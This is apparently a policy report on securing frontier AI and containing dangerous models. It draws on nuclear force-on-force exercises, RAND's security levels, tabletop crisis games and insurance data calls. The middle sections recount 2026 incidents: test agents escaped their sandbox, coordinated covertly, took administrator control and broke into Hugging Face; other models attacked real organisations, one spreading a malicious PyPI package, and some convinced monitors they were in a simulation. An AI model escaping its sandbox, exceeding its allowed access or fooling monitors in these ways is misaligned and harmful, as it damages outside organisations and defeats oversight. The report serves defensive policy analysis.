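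Plant owners know when the mock attackers are coming. Some notice is unavoidable, since an owner has to staff two guard forces and keep live ammunition away from the one in the exercise. But the owner also receives the scenario, because its staff have to prepare the referees' instructions, and it can challenge any part it considers unrealistic. From 2027 it will have three weeks to do this instead of two. The guards are not supposed to find out, but the GAO watched one exercise in which a lapse may have revealed the plan to them. A test can still be useful when plants have notice. In the 1990s, nearly half of the plants lost even though they had strengthened their security in advance.

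Safety limits realism in other ways. Lasers stand in for bullets, and referees stop the action when something is too dangerous to act out. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, the NRC's senior manager, King (2026), told the commissioners that exercises would no longer include some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings. Inspectors will look for those weaknesses by other means. The staff also plan to evaluate an industry-written scoring system that would cap how many of the threat's features a single scenario can combine. King concedes that people may think the exercises no longer test the full threat, which would be a fair criticism of any single exercise, at least.

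The industry has also influenced which threat plants must defend against. When the NRC revised that threat in 2003, its analysts showed a draft to plant owners, who objected that some of the weapons were too expensive to defend against or belonged to a foreign army. The analysts dropped several weapons and settled on a smaller vehicle bomb than they had first considered. The commissioners then removed two more weapons, although one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. NRC officials told the GAO that the analysts had changed their recommendations after reviewing the intelligence again. The GAO could not rule out that explanation, but it found that the process made it look as if the industry had decided what it could afford to defend against. It recommended keeping the analysts away from the industry and setting written criteria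 for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against.

The second recommendation matters more for anyone copying the system. Intelligence analysts can assess what attackers are able to do, but who should have to stop them is a political question. The commissioners may well have been right that private guards could not handle those weapons. But removing the weapons from the threat answered both questions at once, so outsiders could not tell whether the commissioners had changed their view of what attackers could do or of who should have to stop them.

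The industry also manages the mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, manages one team and two power companies manage the other, though the NRC and special forces advisers supervise both. In 2025 the institute asked the commission to stop leading the exercises. As a compromise, King's staff proposed letting owners write the detailed scenarios for the NRC to approve. They wanted to keep two mock attacks per inspection, since a single one may end quickly or test only one route.

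The commissioners went further than their staff had proposed. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), a memorandum of 2 April 2026, records their decision to hold one NRC-led exercise per inspection, describe results as lessons rather than as wins and losses, and let owners help write scenarios. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will observe exercises that plants run themselves rather than lead its own. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes this as phasing out NRC-led drills.

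The NRC argues that its revised inspections will give inspectors a better view of how plants perform. Dropping the labels also has some merit, because King found that owners who were afraid of losing argued over the scenarios instead of learning from them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the new exercises to professional wrestling. The comparison is harsh but has some basis. The commission's own staff had listed independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC as protections against conflicts of interest, and none of these applies when the NRC only observes. The law still requires the commission to reduce such conflicts, and Lyman considers the change legally dubious.

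In June, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules with broader performance goals, as part of a package that the NRC expects to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Owners would have more freedom in how they defend a site, and inspectors would have fewer specific rules to check, so independent exercises would become more important.

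### RAND's five security levels

Few people seem to have proposed outright that AI developers should have a design basis threat, or that a government team should attack them to test whether they can withstand it. The comparison with nuclear plants is therefore mostly an analogy to be tested. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, contains the closest equivalent, a scale of five security levels that each describe defences that should stop a particular class of attacker.

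| Security level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
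| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and recommended measures for each security level. They wanted developers to keep the weights on a few closely controlled systems, give fewer people access, and hire outside teams to attack their defenses as real thieves would. They thought that no developer could yet reach the fifth level and that doing so would probably require help from the government's security agencies.

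RAND's levels resemble a design basis threat in that they start from the attacker, but they are more open than the NRC's version, whose numbers are secret. RAND has no power over developers, and its scale doesn't specify which level a given model needs. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice, however, must aim to stop an outside group nearly the same as RAND's third attacker. Europe therefore already has something like a public design basis threat for signatories' most advanced models, but it has no official team that tests developers' defenses by attacking them.

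Developers also choose which attackers to defend against. When Anthropic introduced stronger security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other groups without state backing, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Anthropic was open about these limits, but nobody outside the company had decided whether someone else should be responsible for stopping those attackers, or who that should be.

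### Proposals for government help

The US government has begun to consider the attackers that companies leave out. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in 2025, called on agencies to work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders, and to write technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same year, would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft. The agency would have to identify which levels of security a company could reach only with substantial government involvement.

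The NRC declined to answer that question for nuclear plants, but the reasons to answer it are stronger for AI. A plant's guards can at least expect the police to come. If a foreign intelligence service is already inside a developer's network, the company may not know whom to call, and an agency that has noticed the intrusion may have no established way to warn the company.

The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has been drafting measures that would let developers reach the fifth level if they decided they needed it. Preparing early makes sense because some of the work takes years, such as replacing a data centre or a chip supplier that a developer no longer trusts. But no exercise will ever include the kind of attack the fifth level describes, which could cost up to $1 billion. Mock attackers could test individual parts of the defence, and a supervisor would have to rely on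 inspection and intelligence for the rest.

### An invented exercise

A government could give every frontier developer the same threat to defend against, such as twenty professional hackers with a year, $5 million, and help from one bribed engineer who has normal access. These attackers would fall between RAND's third and fourth levels of attacker capability.

One developer claims that thieves could not get its model, a 2-terabyte file, out unnoticed. The computers that hold the weights can send out only 2 megabytes a second, which is enough for about 300,000 words of answers to customers, and changing that limit takes two people. The company also checks its outgoing traffic and promises to detect and stop any large leak within three days. Copying the whole file at 2 megabytes a second would take 11.6 days, so the company seems to have plenty of time to stop a theft.

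To test whether a model's weights can be stolen, a government team places a dummy file of the same size, filled with meaningless numbers, behind the same protections as the real weights. Mock attackers then try to steal it. Because they cannot spend a year on the exercise, the referees give them an ordinary employee's account on the first day, which real thieves might need months to obtain. A volunteer plays a bribed engineer. Only three executives and a lawyer know about the exercise, so the security staff who are supposed to notice the theft have no warning.

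The referees let the team take a dummy file a quarter of the full size, because thieves could shrink a model before copying it. Developers often shrink models to make them cheaper to run, though this lowers their quality somewhat.

| What the team copies | Outgoing limit | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full file, 2 terabytes | 2 megabytes a second | 11.6 days |
| Shrunken file, 0.5 terabytes | 2 megabytes a second | 2.9 days |
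| Shrunken file, 0.5 terabytes | 0.5 megabytes a second | 11.6 days |

The shrunken file is out in 2.9 days, shortly before the company's three days are up, so the developer loses its model even though it kept its promise.

The referees would have to define failure before they begin. The clearest failure is a complete, usable copy outside the company's control. They should also count it as a failure if the team gains the power to lift the limit without anyone noticing, even if it runs out of time to do so. If the company stops the transfer but cannot work out how the team got in, the result might be marginal, as when a plant's guards save the reactor but lose some equipment. If a security analyst recognises the exercise and watches the traffic more closely than usual, the referees have learned little and should try again.

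The developer could fix the problem by cutting the limit to 0.5 megabytes a second, but that would cut the service those computers can provide by three-quarters. Detecting leaks within a day would be less disruptive, if the developer can do it. The team should return within a few months to check whether it can, because a thief who has found this weakness won't wait three years to use it.

### Where the analogy is weaker, and where it is stronger

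Thieves can steal a model by copying it, which leaves the original file in place. Fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable uranium, which have to guard against theft as well as sabotage, can detect a shortfall by counting and weighing their material. A developer can check which people and programs opened the file, but thieves might have edited that record. Detection therefore has to be a larger part of the test than at a power plant, where an armed attack would be obvious. Developers may also never discover real thefts, so a supervisor would have few known cases to use in checking whether the exercises are realistic.

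NRC analysts decided against assuming a larger group of attackers partly because the authorities would be more likely to discover it before it struck. That reasoning hardly applies to cyberattacks by a thousand people in government offices abroad, who can attack every developer at once and try again after each failure. Nuclear regulators have also had less practice with cyberattacks than with physical ones. Cybersecurity has been part of their design basis threat since 2007, but regular inspections of it began only in 2022. In 2025 these inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants. Nearly all the findings were minor, and the NRC expects the number to fall. The commissioners have decided to hold the inspections every three years instead of every two.

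The "enemy of the United States" exemption would suit AI developers especially badly. It excludes an unlikely event for a power plant, since bombing a reactor would start a war, but for an AI developer it could exclude the attackers with the most to gain from stealing a model, those in RAND's fourth and fifth levels. A company cannot be expected to defeat all of them alone, but its design basis threat should at least include the less ambitious state operations and name the agency responsible for the rest.

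Insiders are a problem in both industries. Nuclear plants check their employees' backgrounds, test them for drugs and restrict who may enter the most sensitive areas. AI researchers work every day with model weights or with systems that can reach them. If, in a made-up example, each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping a thief, a company with 500 such people has about a 5% chance each year that at least one of them will, and a company with 50 has about a 0.5% chance. This is why Nevo and colleagues wanted to reduce access. Doing so would slow researchers' work, and a developer that restricted access alone would fear falling behind its rivals. Requiring every developer to defend against the same threat would remove some of that fear.

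AI developers are easier to test than nuclear plants in one respect, because mock hackers can use real hacking tools on real defences, while nobody can fire real bullets in an exercise. Mock hackers also don't need a second security force or a safety briefing, so they can arrive unannounced. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme has shown that this kind of testing is workable. Its hired testers attack banks' live systems using methods that intelligence suggests real attackers would use. The main danger is that testers steal the model weights themselves or leave a way in for somebody else. A government would have to vet them at least as carefully as the developer vets the staff who handle the weights.

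A three-year cycle would be much too slow, because attack tools improve within months, and in 2026 AI models themselves broke into outside organisations' systems. The NRC keeps its public rule stable and lets staff revise the secret details, which is worth copying for the same reason. More frequent tests also look affordable. The NRC's current force-on-force inspection takes about 393 hours of inspectors' time. If testing a developer took ten times as long and the government tested five developers every year, it would need about 20,000 hours, or roughly a dozen full-time inspectors, plus the mock attackers.

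The mock attackers in such a test would need the best tools available to real thieves, which will increasingly be the best AI models. The strongest model may be one that the developer has not yet released. The developer would then have to either give the mock attackers access to that model or accept a test against weaker attackers than it may soon face.

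## Could developers and governments contain a dangerous model already in use?

Good security can keep thieves away from a model, but it does nothing about a model that causes harm on the computers where its developer or customers already run it. Someone then has to contain the model, which takes roughly six steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Work out which model is responsible, and whose it is.
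3. Decide who has the authority to act.
4. Restrict the model or shut it down.
5. Warn anyone else who might be affected.
6. Restore normal service without letting the problem return.

The steps rarely happen in that order, and a warning may have to go out before anyone knows which model is responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic had to take these steps in real incidents in 2026, after their models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. These should have been easy cases, because no customers depended on the test runs and the developers or their contractors controlled the machines involved.

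### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability in which some tasks may have had no known solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. They left one another messages on an internal server meant only to supply them with software, and they tricked the server into connecting them to the internet.

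OpenAI staff saw parts of this early. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's longer technical report from August, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and found the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, closed the security hole they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

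The leaders handling the July crash either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. They reasonably fixed the broken server, but they restored service before they understood what had broken it.

The agents then attacked Hugging Face because they guessed that the models and datasets there might include the answers to their test. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates their first action there to 9 July and their last to 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access. In between, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, with the worst of the intrusion happening over a weekend.

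Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, using an AI system that sorts security alerts. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had told law enforcement and knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Neither company yet suspected that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

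They worked it out on 20 July. A new alert the day before had led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI took ten days to shut down its own research model on its own computers. It began stopping the tests on 19 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. Switching off the original model would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different model found a signing key that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again.

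### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins, the earliest in April. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. On 27 July it notified the contractor that had built the tests and the three organisations whose systems the models had entered. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

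The review missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic reported in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Staff had found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. They then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| | Break-in began | Developer found out | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
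| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | The contractor and the affected organisations on 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | The affected parties and the public by September |

No developer in these cases caught its model while it was breaking into another organisation. Hugging Face's own staff ended the first break-in. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real,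 but when researchers re-ran it from points in the same record, it usually kept attacking.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the internet was real. A supervisor who relied on Anthropic's first account would have had the wrong diagnosis for six weeks, even though Anthropic was fairly open.

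All of these models were running without the safeguards used on the public versions, and both companies say those safeguards would have caught or blocked much of the behaviour. They are probably right, so the delays may not be typical of a released product. But misbehaviour is also harder to spot among the ordinary activity of a released model's millions of users, and the developer can't see most of what happens on a customer's own systems.

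### Faster alarms

Since July, OpenAI has extended the AI monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions during training and tests. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page, and is writing down who may decide to pause a model, isolate a system, notify outsiders or restore service.

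The 30-minute rule would have required staff to justify continuing the test on 27 June, when they let it run because they did not think they had a reason to stop it. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, but the company already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, so the next unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour will be a better test of them.

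Anthropic's results show how monitors can fail. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch behaviour like that in the company's incidents. A second set, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's argument that it was in a simulation convinced them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic test in which monitors reviewed each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. They caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20.

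There are too many records for people to review them in place of a model. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million records for a closer look, which Claude carried out in the second stage. At five minutes per record, people would need about 770,000 hours to do that work, or more than 400 people working for a year, to find four incidents.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the American bill on emergency shutdowns mentioned earlier, from Representatives Lieu and Moran. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to slow, suspend or shut down its most powerful models. Developers would have to report serious events such as ten deaths, $100 million of damage or a loss of control, but only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". All the incidents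 in the table happened during structured testing. The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the incidents, so the exemption may have looked harmless.

### What a shutdown costs

Pausing a model that businesses rely on can stop payments, as in the earlier example of the bank whose fraud checks failed, whereas pausing a test only wastes some computer time. Nobody has much practice at estimating the total damage from pausing a model already in use.

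A rough calculation shows why the same alarm could justify one pause and not the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting six hours would add $1 billion of harm if the alarm is genuine. Pausing makes sense if $1 billion multiplied by the chance that the alarm is genuine is more than the pause costs.

| What the developer pauses for six hours | Cost of the pause | Pause if the chance of a real emergency is above |
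|---|---|---|
| A test of an unreleased model | $50,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A released model's ability to run code and use other software | $5 million | 1 in 200 |
| The released model altogether | $100 million | 1 in 10 |

After half an hour with a puzzling alert, an engineer can rarely be sure that the chance of trouble is below 1 in 20,000, so pausing by default works well for tests. For a whole product, the engineer might estimate the chance at 1 in 50 and still leave it running. If the company can switch off the riskiest functions alone, a 1 in 50 chance is enough to justify doing so.

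Developers therefore need controls that can stop a model's activity at different scales. Axios describes such a tool from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. This would help a company control agents in its own systems, but it would be less useful against agents that have found other people's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did.

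A shutdown can also hinder the people responding to the emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator studying malicious code from a criminal writing it. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. If a government ordered a leading model offline during a large cyberattack, every security team using that model would have to find another at the same time.

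### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps its weights private handles every request on servers it controls or rents, so it can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware without the developer's permission, and the developer receives no record of what the model does. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect copies people already have.

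Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model that turns out to be very good at attacking hospitals, and the developer asks them all to delete it. Even if 99% complied, which would be extraordinary, the 500 people who kept it would probably include those who wanted to attack hospitals, and each could make more copies. The European Commission can order a provider to recall such a model, but the provider could not fully carry out the order.

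Governments could still ask cloud companies not to run the model, which would matter for the largest models because few people own enough hardware to run them. But cloud companies would have to recognise the model, and a little further training changes the file. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should stop working without a valid licence. Axios notes that existing versions of this technology would need strengthening against determined tampering, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to require the technology. Chips already in use without it would presumably keep running.

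*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, it recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that there is less for the AI to attack. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, but the same reasoning applies to a dangerous model with public weights, because repairing the hospitals' software would protect them from all 500 copies.

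Public weights also helped the investigators in the Hugging Face case, who could use GLM-5.2 because nobody could switch it off or make it refuse. Criminals can benefit in the same way, and it is unclear which side gains more.

### The crisis games

Governments and researchers have mostly explored these problems through tabletop exercises. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises with AI companies on cyber incidents involving AI systems, and used them to write a guide to voluntary information sharing.

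*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND game about rogue AI. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, investigators establish that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

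The players first wanted to know who was responsible, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they would prepare for a war, perhaps over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They could agree on a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four sessions, they wanted to shut down the affected machines selectively but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which systems to unplug first or what the side effects would be. They would also need the cooperation of the companies that made and ran the machines, and they knew of no plan that covered any of this.

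These findings are plausible, but they are the players' opinions, not measurements of what the government could do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and most of the others were policy analysts. The scenario also assumed that the AI had already spread almost everywhere, which made players very likely to find the available tools inadequate.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a different game, which RAND developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila and ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each time, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded its developer.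 The ministers can put pressure on the developer, but that means admitting they backed the wrong company. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with public weights and few safeguards, so pressure on the first developer is no longer much use.

The officials had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to take the developer's word for it. They also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND study, had found that governments and others lack a common framework for analysing and responding to a loss of control, and that no clear threshold exists for treating one as an emergency.

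Several other groups have run exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND games with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a day-long exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. British financial authorities have an exercise in December 2026. A participant in a simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write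 one that covered them all.

### The games and the real incidents

The real incidents support the RAND players' worry about attribution. Hugging Face had stopped the intruders by 13 July, but finding out whose they were took another week and a conversation between two companies. That delay could have been dangerous if the agents had been attacking water systems across several countries. The European officials' dependence on the developer was also realistic. In the Anthropic cases, the organisations the company reached learned of the break-ins only because it told them.

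The games begin with a disaster already large enough to involve the president's advisers. In the real cases, people of much lower rank made the important decisions much earlier. On 27 June, for example, the staff on call had to judge whether some odd network traffic justified stopping a test. An exercise about that decision would attract fewer former senior officials but might prevent more harm. One team could receive the actual alert, with no hint that it mattered, while another held the late-May observations about the message board. The exercise would test whether the two teams spoke to each other before the agents broke into another company's servers.

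The games also give players more time than they might have in a real incident. RAND's scenario skips a week between its two parts. OpenAI's agents found a batch of working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, were running commands on its servers on 11 July, and by 12 July were collecting passwords across four regions of its cloud. A government that needed two days to assemble the right people would have met after most of the damage was done.

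Developers also hold exercises, but the best-known ones address the political reaction to a catastrophe rather than containment. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for the reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The executives expect politicians to move quickly against AI, and they plan mainly to educate members of Congress in order to influence the laws that follow. This is prudent for the companies, and lawmakers will need to understand the technology, but it does not help anyone find the model or switch it off.

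OpenAI told Curi that its teams also work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, which may well include containment. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi also found that many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. Ideally, those people are rehearsing for the event itself at least as carefully as for the hearings afterwards.

### Making someone act on the findings

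Officials have rehearsed disasters shortly before they happened and still handled them badly. *Stress Testing Governance* (Van Loo, 2022) gives two American examples. Shortly before Hurricane Katrina, agencies simulated a hurricane striking New Orleans, and in 2019 hundreds of officials role-played a pandemic spreading from China. The pandemic exercise exposed critical shortcomings that the agencies had not fixed when COVID-19 arrived. Van Loo argues that organisations left to themselves often save face by designing exercises that hide their failures, and so learn little from them.

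He does not oppose exercises. He cites evidence that intense simulations improve the performance of firefighters, air traffic controllers and others whose jobs involve emergencies, although the evidence is stronger for individuals than for whole organisations. This also fits the idea of drilling the people on call. A pilot who practises an engine failure in a simulator will be flying the plane when an engine fails, but a former deputy secretary who plays a two-hour game at RAND may never return to government.

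Van Loo proposes that the law require leaders of important agencies and businesses to hold exercises, that outsiders oversee the exercises, that the scenarios be more imaginative, and that the results have consequences. American aviation rules already require every major airport to stage a full-scale emergency exercise at least once every three years, but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to practise shutting down a model.

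Anthropic's experience supports the call for imagination. Its models accidentally ended up in a situation its staff had never tested, a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. An outsider might not have thought to test this either, but outsiders from several companies would have had a better chance, since OpenAI's agents had also gone wrong on tasks that seemed impossible.

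The hardest part of an exercise is making sure that the weaknesses it finds get fixed. The RAND games produce lists of missing plans and capabilities, but no player is required to supply them afterwards. OpenAI, by contrast, rewrote its procedures within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, which had embarrassed it publicly. A good exercise would have to create some of the same pressure without a real break-in. The remedy could be as simple as naming a person who must fix each weakness by a given date, then repeating the exercise to check the fix.

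Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes a broader system for responding to incidents. It calls on governments to separate three kinds of communication that tend to be mixed up now: compulsory reports of critical incidents, working contacts for containing an incident in progress, and protected channels for sharing near misses and warning signs. Developers might have used the protected channels to report an event like the one on 27 June, when the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face's servers but were already cooperating in ways nobody had intended. A warning in June might have led Anthropic to check its tests a month sooner.

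Microsoft also wants governments and industry to prepare recovery plans, rehearse severe incidents and write up what they learn. It wants countries to name contact points, agree on what an incident report should contain and hold joint exercises. These arrangements would have helped the RAND players who needed to reach China within days, if China had taken part. Many of the proposals resemble Mengesha's registry of response plans but do not require everyone to answer the same scenario. Their value, by Van Loo's standard, depends on whether a government can make companies take part and then fix the problems the exercises reveal.

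Microsoft proposes that the most important AI systems have a "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or terminate them, is outside their control, and is regularly proven to work. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the idea, because it is a large cloud provider and might well end up operating such brakes for other companies' models. The idea is still good, because OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the server they were supposed to be using and could have disabled a brake on it.

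To test a developer's ability to shut down a model, a supervisor could name one without warning and tell the developer to stop every version of it, including old research versions that hardly anyone uses. The supervisor would then search for any still running. In July, OpenAI did not find its last such version until ten days after the alert.

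## Could insurers estimate the cost of a prescribed AI catastrophe?

Anyone deciding how much to spend on these precautions needs some idea of the damage they would prevent. The earlier examples of the developer's response team and the engineer deciding whether to pause a model used invented figures for that damage. Crisis exercises like RAND's rarely produce real figures, because the players talk through a disaster without adding up its cost.

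The US Treasury already requires insurers to estimate each year what one specified terrorist attack would cost them, as part of a compulsory request for information called a data call. In an August 2026 essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, proposed that the government do something similar for AI catastrophes.

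### How the terrorism data call works

Before September 2001, American business insurance generally covered terrorism. After that month's attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, insurers began to exclude it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage and has the government pay part of the largest losses. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that the first of the program's data calls, or requests to insurers for data, was voluntary and took place in 2016. Since 2017, insurers have been required to respond and to answer questions about a hypothetical attack, with a new scenario each year, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms.

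The form for this year's exercise, the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), describes a hypothetical attack at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in June 2025. Terrorists seize a cargo jet full of fuel as it leaves Dulles airport and blow it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion damages eleven of them and a power substation. At the same moment, malware the terrorists had planted attacks a large cloud provider, and the two attacks together disable all of its American service. A quarter of the service is back after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and all of it after a week.

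Insurers have to accept many details of the scenario as given. The blast destroys all property within 100 metres and half of it between 100 and 300 metres, and 40% of the insured workers in the area die. A common exclusion for failures of critical infrastructure does not apply. Insurers leave ransoms, lawsuits and fines out of their estimates.

A hypothetical insurer illustrates the calculation required by the form. It covers 1,000 businesses, each of which would lose $50,000 per day without the cloud provider. The average outage on the form's timetable is about three days, so losses would total $150 million. A fifth of the businesses have good backups, which reduces the total to $120 million.

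The insurer then works out who would pay. Its deductible under the programme is 20% of the previous year's premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance. If those premiums were $400 million, the insurer would pay the first $80 million itself. The government would pay 80% of the remaining $40 million, or $32 million, and the insurer would pay the other $8 million. A real insurer would also report how much its customers would pay themselves and how much it would recover from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

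A statistical firm collects the answers and gives them to Treasury in aggregated or anonymised form. Added together, the published results for Ashburn look like this:

| Who would pay | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | 4.99 |
| Reinsurers, within those deductibles | 3.52 |
| Federal government | 4.85 |
| Insurers, above their deductibles | 0.64 |
| Reinsurers, above those deductibles | 0.58 |
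| Total | 14.58 |

The cyber losses were about $12.9 billion, roughly eight times the losses from the plane. Together, the two were almost ten times the $1.5 billion that insurers reported for the 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark. The government would eventually recover its share, plus 40%, through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

The Ashburn total is much less precise than it looks in the table. Each insurer must assume that the terrorists attack whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer the most. If one insurer chooses Amazon and another chooses Microsoft, their answers describe two different attacks, and the sum is higher than either attack would cost. Letting the provider vary is a sensible way to find each insurer's worst case, but Treasury would have to name the provider to estimate the cost of one catastrophe. Insurers may also make their estimates fairly quickly,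 since Treasury expects the entire form to take about 90 hours and the scenario is one question among many.

### Who answers, what it costs and the largest loss

Carpenter and colleagues write that at least 90% of the relevant insurers responded to the data call. Treasury's estimates for 2026, which weight insurers by their premiums, mostly support this. The response rates were at least 99.7% for larger American insurers, 85 to 95% for a group of foreign insurers that sell specialised cover in the United States, and only 74.1% or more for small insurers, down from at least 86.4% a year earlier. But small insurers, defined as those with less than $1 billion of relevant premiums and less than $1 billion of capital, do not have to answer the scenario question, and those with under $10 million of premiums can skip the whole data call.

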